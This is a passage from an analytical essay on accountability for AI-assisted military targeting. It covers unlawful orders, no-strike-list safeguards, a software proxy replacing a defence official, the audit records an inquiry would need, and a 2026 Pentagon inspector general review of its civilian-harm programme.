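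Fear of punishment gives an official a reason to be careful. An army can withdraw a bad program and cancel the contract, which puts pressure on the company but not on the software. The threat to officials is often weak too. The captain of the *Vincennes* later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, for his time in command of the ship.

A soldier or official must also refuse a clearly unlawful order. Article 33 of the *Rome Statute*, in Public.Law's online copy, lets a person who obeyed an unlawful order escape responsibility only if he was legally bound to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not "manifestly unlawful". In October 1956, an Israeli border police commander told his men to shoot villagers who broke a curfew, though many were out in the fields and hadn't heard of it. Police in Kafr Qasim killed nearly 50 people, but some officers in other villages,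 who had the same orders, let people go home. Israeli judges ruling on the massacre wrote that the illegality of a manifestly unlawful order flies like a black flag above it.

Designers could also make the software block every strike on a site on the no-strike list, and the block would not depend on an officer's willingness to risk their career. It might have saved the patients in Kunduz. But a superior can have the block removed in an afternoon, whereas dismissing officers who refuse tends to attract notice. Neither safeguard would have saved the people at the water tanks, because an order to attack a fuel depot looks lawful and the tanks were not on any list.

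In *A Theory of Leadership and Its Applications*, Schwab (2023) calls this a different kind of responsibility gap. Schwab, a former military officer and military lawyer, argues that fallible human leaders remain necessary however accurate automated systems become, because governing depends on a trust between people that machines can't reproduce. The people at the tanks might answer that they would prefer whichever system kills fewer of them. Schwab's argument is stronger for strike authorisation than for planning, since a trusted official can use an accurate system to prepare a decision and still make it herself.

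### If a copy of the leader replaces the official

Suppose a leader-preference system replaces a defence secretary who approved strikes on the president's behalf. The secretary had legal duties. He could have been liable for consciously disregarding clear signs of a crime, and a legislature could have summoned him. Without him, only the president and the people who run the system are left to answer for a wrong strike.

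The president could say that he never saw the strike. Prosecutors would reply that he had told the system how to choose for him, much as if he had issued a standing order. That reply is strong when the system applied a rule he had really accepted, but weak when it only predicted his consent. In the earlier worked example, the fitted formula approved a strike with 20 expected deaths, although the leader would have refused any strike with more than ten. He would still be answerable for handing the decision to a system that nobody had tested on strikes of that size, and its designers would be answerable for letting it produce an answer.

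A system that used a leader's answers to several hundred paired choices would provide unusually good evidence of how many civilian deaths he was willing to accept for a given military gain. Few leaders have ever put this in writing. A leader who realised that his answers could serve as evidence might answer more carefully, or less honestly.

If the system only advises, the president remains responsible for his decision. But he may tell the public that his advisers agreed, when the "adviser" was a system forecasting his own opinion. Laird, who held back Nixon's bombing order in 1970, later explained what he had done and why. If a leader-preference system had been in his place, nobody could have delayed the order or answered questions about it afterwards.

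### Records for an inquiry

Courts judge a commander on the situation as it appeared to her at the time. In 1948 an American military tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needless destruction in northern Norway, one of several charges against him, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind. To apply the same test to an officer who relied on software, investigators need a record of the information she had.

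| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Stored inputs, with their dates | Whether the picture of the site was a week old or seven years old |
| Model version, settings and threshold | Whether an update had changed the results |
| Score and everything else on the screen | What the officer could have known |
| Time spent and files opened | Whether she looked at anything besides the score |
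| Reasons for approval, in her own words | What she relied on |
| Dismissed alerts and rejected nominations | Whether the staff ever turned a target down |

Investigators need to know which version of the model was used, because vendors update their software and a test of the current version may not reproduce the old mistake. If the system was a language model, they also need its original output, because a rerun may word it differently. If the rejected nominations were kept too, investigators could estimate how well the staff separated good recommendations from bad ones, at least for sites where the truth was later established.

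These records can be misleading. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a file may have studied the same site all the previous day, and another may have left a file open while away from the desk. Officers can fall into the habit of typing "valid military objective" as their written reason, though investigators could notice if hundreds of approvals carried the same phrase. Writing a specific reason would take perhaps 30 seconds. For 1,000 targets a day, that comes to a little over eight hours, shared among the whole staff.

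Müller and colleagues mention that NATO lists "explainability and traceability" among its principles for military AI. That principle is worth little if the command under investigation, or the company that sold the software, can alter or delete the logs. A copy held by an inspector outside the chain of command would help, and it could stay secret.

### The inspector general's review

In August 2022, after a series of mistaken strikes, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce harm to civilians and to respond better when it happened. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported on 13 May 2026 that the department had not fully achieved any of the objectives. The evaluation covered the programme as a whole and did not assess any AI system or any particular strike.

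By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four, according to the main text, though an appendix lists six as mostly complete and five as partly complete. That month two senior officials proposed cutting back the programme. The secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the work largely stopped. The steering committee had not met since December 2024, staff left or moved to other jobs, and the Army ended funding for a database of civilian harm.

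Some of the problems were older. At least 14 parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. The database was due for first use in October 2025, but according to the appendix, people who tested it had found it unusable.

The DoD Office of Inspector General found no minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions that every assessment should answer. The Joint Staff had not set standard levels of certainty for positively identifying a target, so "confident" could mean different things in different commands. In 2023 the Army reopened a school to train people to challenge a team's assumptions, a role General Said had recommended after the Kabul strike, but it has since stopped paying for the instructors.

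The watchdog concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires. A Just Security article by a member of an advocacy group puts this more strongly, as a finding that the Pentagon "is violating" the policy and the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied to the watchdog that the department did comply, because it had named a senior official for the task and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence still had full-time staff. The watchdog answered that the law also requires that official and the centre to carry out specific work, and it left its recommendations open.

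Members of Congress responded quickly to the report. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, accused the Army secretary of breaking the law on civilian harm. Two other Democrats, Crow and Warren, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how he would correct the failings. A former head of harm assessments at the centre thought the watchdog had been too gentle and called the report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026).

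The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) cites the centre's own annual report, which shows that staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, seven of them civilians. Officials told the reporter that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

The centre has developed an AI assistant that analyses data on the civilians in an area of operations. It reportedly cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, but The Intercept gives no figure for its accuracy. To check the assistant's assessments against what happened to civilians in real operations, the Pentagon would need the kind of records that the abandoned database was meant to hold.
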